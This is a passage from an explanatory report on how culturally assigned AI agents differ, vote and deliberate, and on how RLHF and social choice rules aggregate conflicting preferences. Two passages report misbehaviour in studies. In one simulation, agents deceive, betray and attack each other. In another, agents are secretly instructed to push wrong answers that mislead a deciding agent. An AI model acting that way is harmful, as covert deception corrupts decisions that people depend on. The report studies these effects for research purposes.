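| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 31.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 28.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 25.06 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 20.44 |
| *The five countries' most common answers* | | *44.07* |

Of the 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and Qwen2.5 lowest. The average score was 28.75, about two-thirds of the human figure. Newer models were not generally more diverse, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than both older GPT models in the study. The newest models tested came out in April 2026, so current models may score differently, but these results give little reason to expect the gap with humans to close by itself as models improve.

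Some of the measured diversity is random, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Five agents all told they are Chinese should score 0 for diversity if they answer consistently, but they scored up to 15.21 on the nine models Xu and colleagues checked.

Random errors unrelated to culture add to the squared distance between agents. If a group scores 30 and noise alone would score 15, the underlying diversity is therefore about √(30² − 15²), or 26, not 15. The human figure contains much less noise, because each country's most common answer comes from a large sample. The real gap between agents and humans is therefore probably somewhat wider than the difference in scores.

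On the other hand, the human benchmark may be too high. Suppose that on a ten-point question, 30% of people in one country answer 10 and the rest are spread evenly from 3 to 9. In another country, 30% answer 1 and the rest are spread evenly from 2 to 8. The most common answers are 9 points apart, but the averages, 7.2 and 3.8, are only 3.4 points apart. An agent asked for a typical answer could reasonably give the average, and a group of such agents would look too similar even if the model represented each country accurately.

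### Are more diverse agents more accurate?

Suppose the typical answer to a four-point question is 1 in Nigeria and 4 in New Zealand. A model that swapped these answers would match the human diversity exactly but be as wrong as possible about both countries. A model that answered 2 for Nigeria and 3 for New Zealand would be much closer to each country but have only a third of the diversity.

Xu and colleagues found both patterns in milder forms. Agents running on Grok 3 gave answers close to their countries' but also close to each other's. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from each other but were less accurate. Across the 18 models, the correlation between diversity and accuracy was −0.12. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The study does show that a developer who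 checks only whether each agent resembles its country can miss how alike the agents are.

Running the agents on different models can make them less alike. Xu and colleagues scored all 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) ways to assign 18 models to five countries. The most diverse combination gained 1.65 points over the best single model, closing about a fifth of the gap to the human figure. A more balanced combination gained 3.18 points of diversity and 1.21 points of accuracy over a comparable single model.

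These are the best results out of nearly two million, so some of the gain is probably luck. Mixing models can also add disagreement unrelated to culture. Five "Chinese" agents on five different models would presumably disagree more than five on the same model, but they would not represent China any better.

Choosing other countries didn't help much either. Xu and colleagues tested all 11,628 possible groups of five from 19 countries on each of three models. Even the most diverse groups scored only between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model. As the group grew from 2 countries to 19, its diversity fell further behind that of the most diverse human group of the same size.

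### A vote on thirteen projects

To see whether diversity affects decisions, Xu and colleagues had the most and the least diverse of those groups of five vote on 13 public projects. Each agent voted 20 times, choosing exactly four projects each time without seeing the others' choices. Each group therefore cast 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 approvals, and no project could receive more than 100.

The less diverse group concentrated its approvals on a few projects, while the more diverse group spread them over many more. Xu and colleagues ran the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a small Gemini model and got similar results each time.

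They applied no funding rule, however, and their written results describe how widely support was spread without saying which projects would have been funded. A wider spread is compatible with exactly the same winners, as these invented numbers show:

| | Jobs | Spending platform | Ethics education | Mental health | Other nine projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less diverse group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
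| More diverse group | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 150 in total, at most 20 each |

If the budget covers four projects of equal cost, both groups fund the same four under the standard count. For the second group, a proportional rule might fund one of the other nine projects, so whether the winners change could depend on the rule as well as the voters.

Another problem is that repeating the votes, though it helps to show each agent's usual preferences, mixes disagreement between agents with inconsistency within each one in the group's totals. Five identical agents who picked their four projects at random each time would give every project about 31 approvals, spreading the votes as evenly as possible without any disagreement between cultures. Comparing the agents' average ballots would separate disagreement from inconsistency.

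### Was diversity the cause?

The agents voted alone, so any difference between the two groups comes from which agents were in them. But the groups differed both in which countries they contained and in how culturally distant those countries were, so the effect of diversity can't be isolated. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result descriptive. They also chose the two most extreme groups out of 11,628, so the contrast is probably much larger than it would be between two ordinary groups.

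The choice of projects made it more likely that the agents would decide differently. Xu and colleagues used a language model to turn each of the World Values Survey's 13 subjects into a project. For example, the questions on religion became the heritage festival, and those on corruption became a website for tracking public spending. They had selected the more diverse group because its members disagreed on this same survey, so agreement on the projects would be surprising. Cycle lanes, playgrounds and street trees might divide the group much less.

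A better test would not need many more votes. If one agent from each of the 19 countries voted 20 times, the 380 ballots would be enough to work out the result for all 11,628 groups, because an agent's vote doesn't depend on who else is in its group. Researchers could then compare groups with similar average values but different levels of diversity, and count how often the winners differ.

### Do AI voters choose what people would?

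Differences between AI groups are evidence about human groups only if the agents vote roughly as people do. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI voters, starting from an experiment in which 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich. It then gave the same task to 180 AI voters running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 running on Llama 2, both now old models.

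In some runs, each AI voter also received one student's profile, which listed district, preferred type of project and concern about cost. The table shows the percentage of project pairs that came out in the same order in the AI vote and the students' vote, calculated from the study's correlations. Chance would give 50%.

| | Without profiles | With profiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70% | 77% |
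| Llama 2 | 48% | 56% |

Without profiles, GPT-4 voters strongly favoured transport projects, especially those for cyclists. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on a stereotype of university students. The profiles reduced this bias but introduced another, because GPT-4 voters then stuck more closely to their own district and favourite type of project than the students, who gave only about half their votes to such projects. An agent told to vote as a typical Brazilian might similarly stick to that description more closely than a Brazilian would.

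The AI voters were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When the list of projects was reversed, only about 40% of project pairs kept their relative order in Llama 2's results. Reversing the list affected GPT-4 less, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. The budget experiment may have a similar problem. Its instructions showed a sample ballot for projects 2, 5, 8 and 11 (the cameras, a technology centre, green energy and social inclusion), which might have nudged some agents towards those four.

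Agents' votes can also differ because of randomness rather than values. When Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 1.5, the average difference between ballots rose from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group's overall ranking stayed about as close to the students' as before.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) also concludes that simulating people with AI models is still an inadequate substitute for asking them. It compared people's own answers with those of models given no cultural instruction, an instruction naming the culture, or demographic details, and those of models with extra training on cultural data. It also found that demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much on Schwartz's values as whole cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on its measure).

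### Do agents change their answers in company?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents answer differently when they know the others' answers. Before answering each survey question again, an agent saw the previous answers of the other four, labelled by culture, and was told it could take them into account. Social identity theory suggests that contact with outsiders can strengthen people's attachment to their own group. If agents behaved that way, diversity should have risen.

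It fell in every group tested, by an average of 1.27 points after one round. It did not recover over four more rounds, and in many groups it kept falling. But the agents' accuracy for their own cultures rose slightly on average after the first round, so they were not simply abandoning their assigned identities.

This looks like an interaction effect, though on survey answers instead of votes, and it is small, at about 4% of a typical score. The agents read a note inviting them to consider the other answers, so some movement towards those answers is expected. Seeing four other answers may also make an agent's own answer less random, which could explain part of the fall. Showing five "Chinese" agents each other's answers would test this, because any fall in their score could not come from cultures converging.

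In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used longer exchanges and got a different result. Groups of five agents discussed subjects that real citizens' assemblies had considered, such as climate policy, health care and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Each agent rated a set of statements and ranked several policies before and after two rounds of discussion. Most groups ran on a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, and a few used several models.

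| Group | Average distance before | Average distance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in citizens' assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| AI agents with a basic instruction to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| AI agents with detailed advice on deliberating well | 6.51 | 6.77 |

The agents began about a third as diverse as the people and moved slightly apart, whereas the people moved closer together. The agents' diversity started low partly because they had no assigned identities and the researchers had set the temperature to zero, so most groups consisted of near-copies of one agent. Groups that mixed different models are a fairer comparison, but their diversity also started at only about 9.5.

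Flechtner then gave agents different values in a smaller trial of 60 discussions, sorting the participants in each human assembly into five clusters with similar views and writing an agent profile for each cluster. This raised the starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, probably in part because each agent came from a different cluster, while two people in a real assembly may well belong to the same one. So agents can be too similar or too different, depending on how much detail the instructions include about what each agent wants.

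These agents did influence each other. Their agreement about the statements was 0.066 higher on a correlation scale after the discussion, close to the 0.077 rise in human assemblies. Agreement about policies rose by 0.104 among people but did not change among the agents. A vote after the discussion might well have had the same result as one before it, although the result could have changed if the agents' views on the policies had all shifted in the same direction. The trial covered only three subjects and two models, so this evidence is tentative.

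The two studies do not settle whether culturally different agents become more alike when they interact. Xu and colleagues showed agents only the others' answers, one question at a time, which makes it easy to move towards them. Flechtner's agents had to discuss a whole subject, and in the main study they disagreed so little at the start that they could hardly converge. Settling the question for votes would require the same test as for people, with ballots before and after discussion in both culturally mixed and uniform groups.

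### Writing rules and sharing resources

In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let agents interact for much longer. They created groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents with values from Schwartz's list. To give an agent its values, they had the model write a story about facing an ethical dilemma and then reflect on what the story revealed about its values, rather than simply telling it that it valued, say, security. The agents chatted in pairs for 25 rounds, and each then proposed two rules for their community.

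The researchers sorted the rules into three types, which they named after political philosophers:

| Type of rule | What it emphasises | Agents without assigned values | Agents with assigned values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rousseauian | Consensus and inclusion | Nearly 90% | 80.3% |
| Lockean | Individual rights and fair procedures | Fewer than with assigned values | 15.7% |
| Hobbesian | Hierarchy and order | Not given | About 4%, if the three types cover all the rules |

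If 30 agents propose 60 rules, this is a change from about 54 Rousseauian rules to 48. The agents never voted on which rules to adopt, and a majority vote between the types would have had the same winner in both cases. As in the budget experiment, the proposals became more varied, but there is no evidence that the decision would have changed. The experiment also compares agents with assigned values to agents without them, so it does not isolate the effect of diversity. A group of 30 agents who all valued power might also have proposed fewer Rousseauian rules.

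Huang and colleagues also created uniform groups, and report that groups with a balanced mix of values scored higher on "emergence". This score combines depth of conversation, quality of rules and resilience to problems, but they do not define it precisely enough to make clear what a higher number means. They warn in their summary that extreme diversity makes groups unstable, yet in their results they describe scores that keep rising up to the most diverse groups, only more slowly towards the end.

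*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with a clearer measure of success, the number of agents that survive. Each day, twenty-five GPT-4o agents chose where to work and shared what their workplace produced. An agent that ran out of resources was removed. Agents could also send messages, give resources away or attack each other.

In the main runs, all the agents received the same instruction to hold or reject one of Schwartz's ten values. Communities without benevolence or security quickly collapsed. Those that emphasised power stayed small, and their agents betrayed and deceived each other more. Although tradition is a central value in many cultures, removing it made communities slightly more robust. Conformity hardly mattered. These runs show that a group's values can change what happens to it, but they don't test the effect of diversity because each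 group was uniform.

In other runs, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction to only some of the agents. Survival changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents rejected benevolence, and when about three-quarters valued power. In a secret ballot, replacing a quarter of the members changes at most a quarter of the votes. But when agents can attack each other, a minority can affect everyone's survival, and the result for a mixed group need not be halfway between the results for two uniform groups.

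The setting was deliberately harsh, with scarce resources and no police or courts, so it probably exaggerates how much a group depends on its members' goodwill. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the exact tipping points vary between models.

### Who makes the final decision?

*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems in which several AI agents work together. Most either let one agent decide, often after hearing from the others, or chose the option with the most first-choice votes. None used the Borda count or any other rule that takes each agent's full ranking into account.

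Zhao and colleagues tried such rules on multiple-choice exam questions, with ten agents running on the same model. On one widely used test, a single GPT-4 agent picked at random was right 75.6% of the time, while six voting rules scored between 81.9% and 82.5%. Voting helped, but the choice of rule hardly mattered. We would expect this from ten copies of one model, since voting rules tend to give different results only when voters disagree in complicated ways. We can therefore learn little from this test about which rule would suit agents with different cultural values, whose decisions also can't be checked against an answer key.

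Other systems use a mixed group only as a step towards a single answer. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, create several agents with values taken from World Values Survey respondents who resemble the person whose views they want to predict. A separate judging agent, rather than a voting rule, then merges the agents' answers and determines how much each one counts. On four backbone models, the method matched regional survey data better than competing methods.

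An agent that decides for a group can be swayed by the others even when they are wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five others, some or all of whom had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models remained fairly accurate with one or two such agents, but their accuracy fell sharply once there were three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, an agent running on Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

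When a question contained too little information for a firm conclusion, the deciding agent resisted one or two misleading opinions but quickly yielded when most of the opinions were misleading. When the facts were clear, even one misleading opinion lowered its accuracy, but accuracy fell more gradually as misleading opinions were added. Questions about values may be closer to the first kind, because no fact in the question settles them. If so, a deciding agent might side with whichever culture has the most agents in the group, and so protect minorities no better than majority rule does.

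Letting a third agent hear both sides and decide could also be less equal than majority rule. Ko and colleagues found that the deciding agent was more easily misled by longer arguments and by agents running on more capable models. In a vote, the Nigerian and New Zealand agents count equally whatever models they run on. If a third agent decides, whichever of the two has the better model may have more influence, even though model quality has nothing to do with the merits of either country's values.

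## What happens to disagreement when an AI model learns from pooled preferences?

Training an AI model on many people's pooled preferences reduces any disagreement to a single score for each answer. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank answers as a Borda count would, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others reject. The scores show little about how strongly people feel, and under less ideal conditions they can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

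### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three stages. In the first, people see a prompt and two possible answers, and choose the one they prefer. In the second, the developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual method assumes that the scores determine how likely people are to choose each answer, according to a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

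chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of answer 1 − score of answer 2))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses answer 1 is 50%. If answer 1 leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%. The developer adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

In the third stage, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is larger if the penalty is weaker. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the other when β is 1, but about 150 times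 as likely when β is 50. The model can therefore almost always choose one answer over another even when the raters only narrowly preferred it.

### Voting or measurement?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF is a social choice problem, so the result can depend on the aggregation rule. In their example, 23 people rank three options, which could be three answers to a prompt:

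| People | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A, but A wins by instant runoff. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranked pairs rule breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Collecting only a sample of opinions, as AI developers do, doesn't avoid such problems. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves versions of Arrow's theorem for rules that use only some people's views on some issues.

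The Bradley–Terry method treats the same data as measurements of one true score for each answer, and treats disagreement as measurement error. If this assumption is right, pooling everyone's choices makes sense because the errors cancel out.

Some disagreement is error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or prefer a confident but wrong answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no real preference between the answers and choose one anyway. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%.

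A high estimate of noise is weak evidence against real differences in values. An even split between two answers could come from raters choosing at random or from two equal groups with firm, opposing views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous questions, different interpretations and different values as well as to mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates mistakes from real disagreement by removing logically inconsistent labels and keeping differences of judgement. Asking the same people again would be another check, since those with firm views should repeat their answers.

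The view that disagreement is noise is probably close to right for a question about arithmetic and badly wrong for one about divorce. Developers who use the same method for both are treating the divorce question as if it had a correct answer that some cultures are worse at seeing.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues explain what the Bradley–Terry method does when people really disagree. They assume ideal conditions, in which the developer knows exactly what share of people prefers each answer over every other and can give any answer any score. We can also assume that every pair comes up equally often.

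The method minimises a total loss. Each comparison adds ln(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)), which is large if the loser has the higher score. Suppose the scores imply that answer y beats answer z with probability p, while the share of people who actually prefer y is w. Raising y's score slightly changes the loss at a rate of −(1 − p) for each person who prefers y, and p for each person who prefers z. The average over everyone is

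−w(1 − p) + (1 − w)p = p − w

At the best score for y, these rates must add up to zero across all of y's opponents, because otherwise a slightly different score would reduce the loss. So y's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. An answer with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates, which is the order the Borda count gives.

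In the example of 23 people, the best scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A:

| Contest | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the scores predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C against A | 65% | 57% |
| B against C | 57% | 49% |
| A against B | 52% | 44% |

Every prediction is about 8 points too low, and two of them have the wrong winner, because a single score for each answer can't represent a cycle. The errors cancel in each answer's average win rate. For example, C wins 65% of its comparisons with A and 43% of those with B, an average of 54%, and the predicted rates of 57% and 51% have the same average.

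This mathematics is much older than AI. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of averages to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

### An answer that one culture loves and another rejects

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, many developers keep only the majority's choice. Every w then becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's average win rate becomes the share of its contests that it wins by majority. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

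Suppose someone asks an AI model what to do about a mother who can no longer live alone, and raters compare three possible answers. Duty is the answer that the family must take her in, Balanced sets out several options, and Vague only suggests talking to a professional. From best to worst, raters from culture 1 rank them Duty, Balanced, Vague, while raters from culture 2 rank them Balanced, Vague, Duty.

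| | Duty | Balanced | Vague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average win rate if 60% of raters are from culture 1 | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority contests won if 60% are from culture 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average win rate if 40% are from culture 1 | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Majority contests won if 40% are from culture 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the full split, Duty comes second whether the culture that loves it makes up 60% or 40% of the raters. With majority labels, it comes first at 60% and last at 40%, behind even Vague, which nobody ranks first. Using majority labels therefore makes the result depend far more on who supplies the comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* also cites earlier research in which majority voting on labels under-represented some social groups.

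Keeping the split has its own drawback. Balanced beats Duty in the first row even though 60% of the raters prefer Duty, just as the compromise beat the majority's favourite in the earlier example with nine voters. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda-style scoring favours bland options over distinctive ones. When someone from either culture wants firm moral advice, the model may have learned to list considerations instead.

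Developers can preserve disagreement among raters if they have several raters' judgments of each comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets of this kind, and trains one reward model on the proportion of raters who preferred each response and another on the majority's choices.

### Several copies of the same answer

The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding or removing one answer can change how the others rank. Without Vague, Duty would beat Balanced by 60 to 40.

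Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Suppose the sample contains four versions of Duty that differ only in wording, along with one Balanced and one Vague, and raters split evenly between any two versions of Duty. Balanced is now compared with four versions of Duty, each of which it beats only 40% of the time, so its average win rate falls from 70% to 52%. Each version of Duty averages 54%, so Duty now ranks above Balanced even though no rater's opinion has changed.

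This probably matters in practice because language models usually write the answers that people compare, and a model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-duplicates can substantially shift the scores of standard RLHF. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If the four versions of Duty together count as one answer, Balanced leads again, by 70% to 57%. In a small test where language models both wrote and judged the answers, adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

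The remedy requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and assumes that people value similar answers about equally. That assumption may fail across cultures. If two answers differ only in what they call a disputed territory, most raters and software would treat them as near-duplicates, but the people who live there would not.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If each answer can have any score, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score, because the Borda count respects unanimity. Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from features that many answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the score is a weighted sum of these features, the answer that everyone prefers can get the lower score.

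Their proof uses six answers, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that four are enough. In a four-answer example with invented numbers, the features are how much an answer defers to elders and how warm it is. Camp 1, with 60% of the raters, likes deference and cares three times as much about warmth. Camp 2 dislikes deference and is indifferent to warmth.

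| Answer | Deference | Warmth | Value to camp 1 | Value to camp 2 | Learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

Both camps prefer D to C, but the reward model gives C the higher score. Its best weights, about 0.2 for deference and 0.1 for warmth, are a compromise between the camps on the other five pairs of answers, where the differences are up to a few thousand times larger. With these weights, D's small loss of deference outweighs its equally small gain in warmth.

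Disagreement causes the problem by keeping the weights small. If all the raters belonged to camp 1, larger weights would always fit their choices better, and the model could rank every pair correctly. With two opposed camps, large weights produce confident predictions that are badly wrong about one camp. The method therefore keeps the weights small and gives up accuracy on comparisons that matter little to the overall fit.

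Hollender and Kraiczy find that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity, whether its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. Ge and colleagues prove that in the weighted-sum setting, every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair also sometimes violates unanimity. They offer a modified Copeland rule that never reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data instead. They show that under suitable assumptions, the usual method respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the differences are all the same size.

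These proofs show that failures exist, but not how often real reward models fail. The reversed pair in the example is almost a tie, so the harm is tiny. Complete agreement is also rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the voters. A model could then rank an answer above one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

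### A lottery instead of a score

Another approach drops the single score and works directly with the pairwise majorities. If the majorities form a cycle, every answer in it loses to another, but choosing among the answers at random can avoid this. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that no single answer or other mixture of answers beats the lottery on average.

In the cycle among 23 people, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks each answer with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against a rival who always offers A, B loses by 1 and C wins by 7, so the lottery's average margin is 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0. The average is also 0 against a rival who always offers B or always offers C.

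The Borda winner, C, has only a 9% chance in this lottery. Its Borda score comes largely from its big win over A, and it loses to B head to head. A model trained strongly on the Bradley–Terry scores would answer C almost every time, whereas the lottery reflects the group's lack of a settled favourite.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. The developer trains the model to produce answers that people would prefer to any rival model's, usually by having it compete against versions of itself. For a single prompt and without a penalty term, the ideal result is the maximal lottery.

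The method shares out answers between groups only when there is a cycle or a tie. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. When 60% of raters come from culture 1, Duty beats both rivals, so Nash learning would give that answer every time, even though 40% of raters rank it last. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can.

### How much does ignoring intensity cost?

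None of these rules measures how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of people rate answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.5, while 40% rate X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, X wins by 60 to 40. But Y has the higher average rating, or average welfare, at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 for X. With only two answers, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and the maximal lottery all choose X.

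People sometimes choose an answer they like slightly less, and this inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with ratings between 0 and 1. A number that Halpern and colleagues call η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in rating. The chance that someone chooses X over Y is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η × (rating of X − rating of Y))). If η is 0, everyone chooses at random, and if η is very large, everyone almost always chooses the answer they rate higher.

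| η | Share of the 60% who choose X | Share of the 40% who choose X | Total for X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

When η is 5, many of the people who slightly prefer X choose Y by mistake, while almost nobody who strongly prefers Y chooses X. Y then wins, as it should if the aim is the highest average welfare. Noise helps here because it makes weak preferences count for less. When η is 50, a slight preference counts almost as much as a strong one, and X wins.

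Distortion measures the worst that can happen. It is the highest average welfare that was possible divided by the average welfare of what the method chose, in whichever case makes this ratio largest. In the example, choosing X instead of Y gives a ratio of 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9. For RLHF without its penalty term, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most of order η². For Nash learning it is about η/2. Their exact formulas give these limits:

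| η | Nash learning | RLHF without the penalty, upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

If η is 10, Nash learning always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average welfare. RLHF is guaranteed to achieve at least a twenty-fifth, though its true worst case may be better.

When there are many possible answers, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a better result than Nash learning. Suppose η is 10 and one person in 21 rates a particular answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 20 people rate that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The one person chooses the special answer practically every time, and each of the others chooses it 47.5% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The remaining answers also tie with each other. The totals therefore don't distinguish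 the special answer from the rest, even though its average welfare is five times that of any other. A small culture that cares intensely about one issue would be in this position if the majority hardly minded either way.

The penalty term can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, in which raters nearly always compare the first two with the third, but the original model almost never produces the third. The penalty keeps the model from moving to the third answer, so RLHF has to select one of the other two, using scores that depend on how they compared with the third. If η is 10, one person in 5,000 rates the second answer at 1, and everyone else rates it at 0 and the first at 0.1, RLHF can select the second, even though the first has about 500 times its average welfare. In such cases, the distortion grows exponentially with η.

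*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, gives a more favourable view. It shows that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model gives. Without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has a distortion of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by asking people to compare answers that the model tends to write. Even so, a distortion of order η can be large if people choose consistently. All these bounds also concern average welfare, which can be high while a minority does badly.

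### What a second question reveals

Suppose one population is indifferent between traditional and liberal answers, and another consists of two equal camps with strong opposing views. If each person makes one comparison, both populations split 50–50. If each person makes two such comparisons, the populations can be told apart, because everyone in the divided population who chooses the traditional answer the first time does so again, while only half do in the indifferent population.

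*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves how much can be learned about disagreement from one or two comparisons per person. The proof assumes that each person's rating of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, that people differ in their weights, and that researchers can test any combination of features on a large population. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person reveals the average weights but not how much people differ from that average. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of weights, including the number and size of any groups of like-minded people.

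Different assumptions explain why average weights are enough to find the answer with the highest average welfare, even though one comparison per person was found not to be enough. Ge and colleagues give everyone's set of weights the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anybody else. Gölz and colleagues allow one person to care intensely and another hardly at all. Harsanyi's theorem also left open how to compare this intensity between people.

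How an answer's value is spread across people matters to anyone who wants more than a high average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one that has the same average but is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The first answer scores higher under a rule that multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But a developer with only one comparison per person can't tell which answer is which.

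A developer can also find out without asking a second question. Ge and colleagues show that one question is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues mention research that uses response times, because people may take longer to choose when they have little preference either way. A second answer is useful only if the developer knows it came from the same person, and preference datasets typically leave out who made each comparison.

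## Does consulting a more diverse public change an AI model?

Changing who gives feedback on an AI model can change how the model behaves, but the measured effects are fairly small. Which answers people compare and how researchers combine the ratings can matter as much as who the people are. None of the main studies fully isolates the effect of diversity. That would require training two models by the same method, one on feedback from a mixed group and one on feedback from a uniform group with similar average views.

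### Who picks the best model?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own subjects, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

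In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that answers should have qualities such as being factual, fluent and helpful (average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100). They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating for that was 54, and ratings varied widely. We should therefore expect the choice of raters to matter more for some questions than for others.

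Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into head-to-head contests between models. They then imagined a user who keeps switching between models and tends to move towards those that win more contests. They ranked models higher the more time this user would spend with them.

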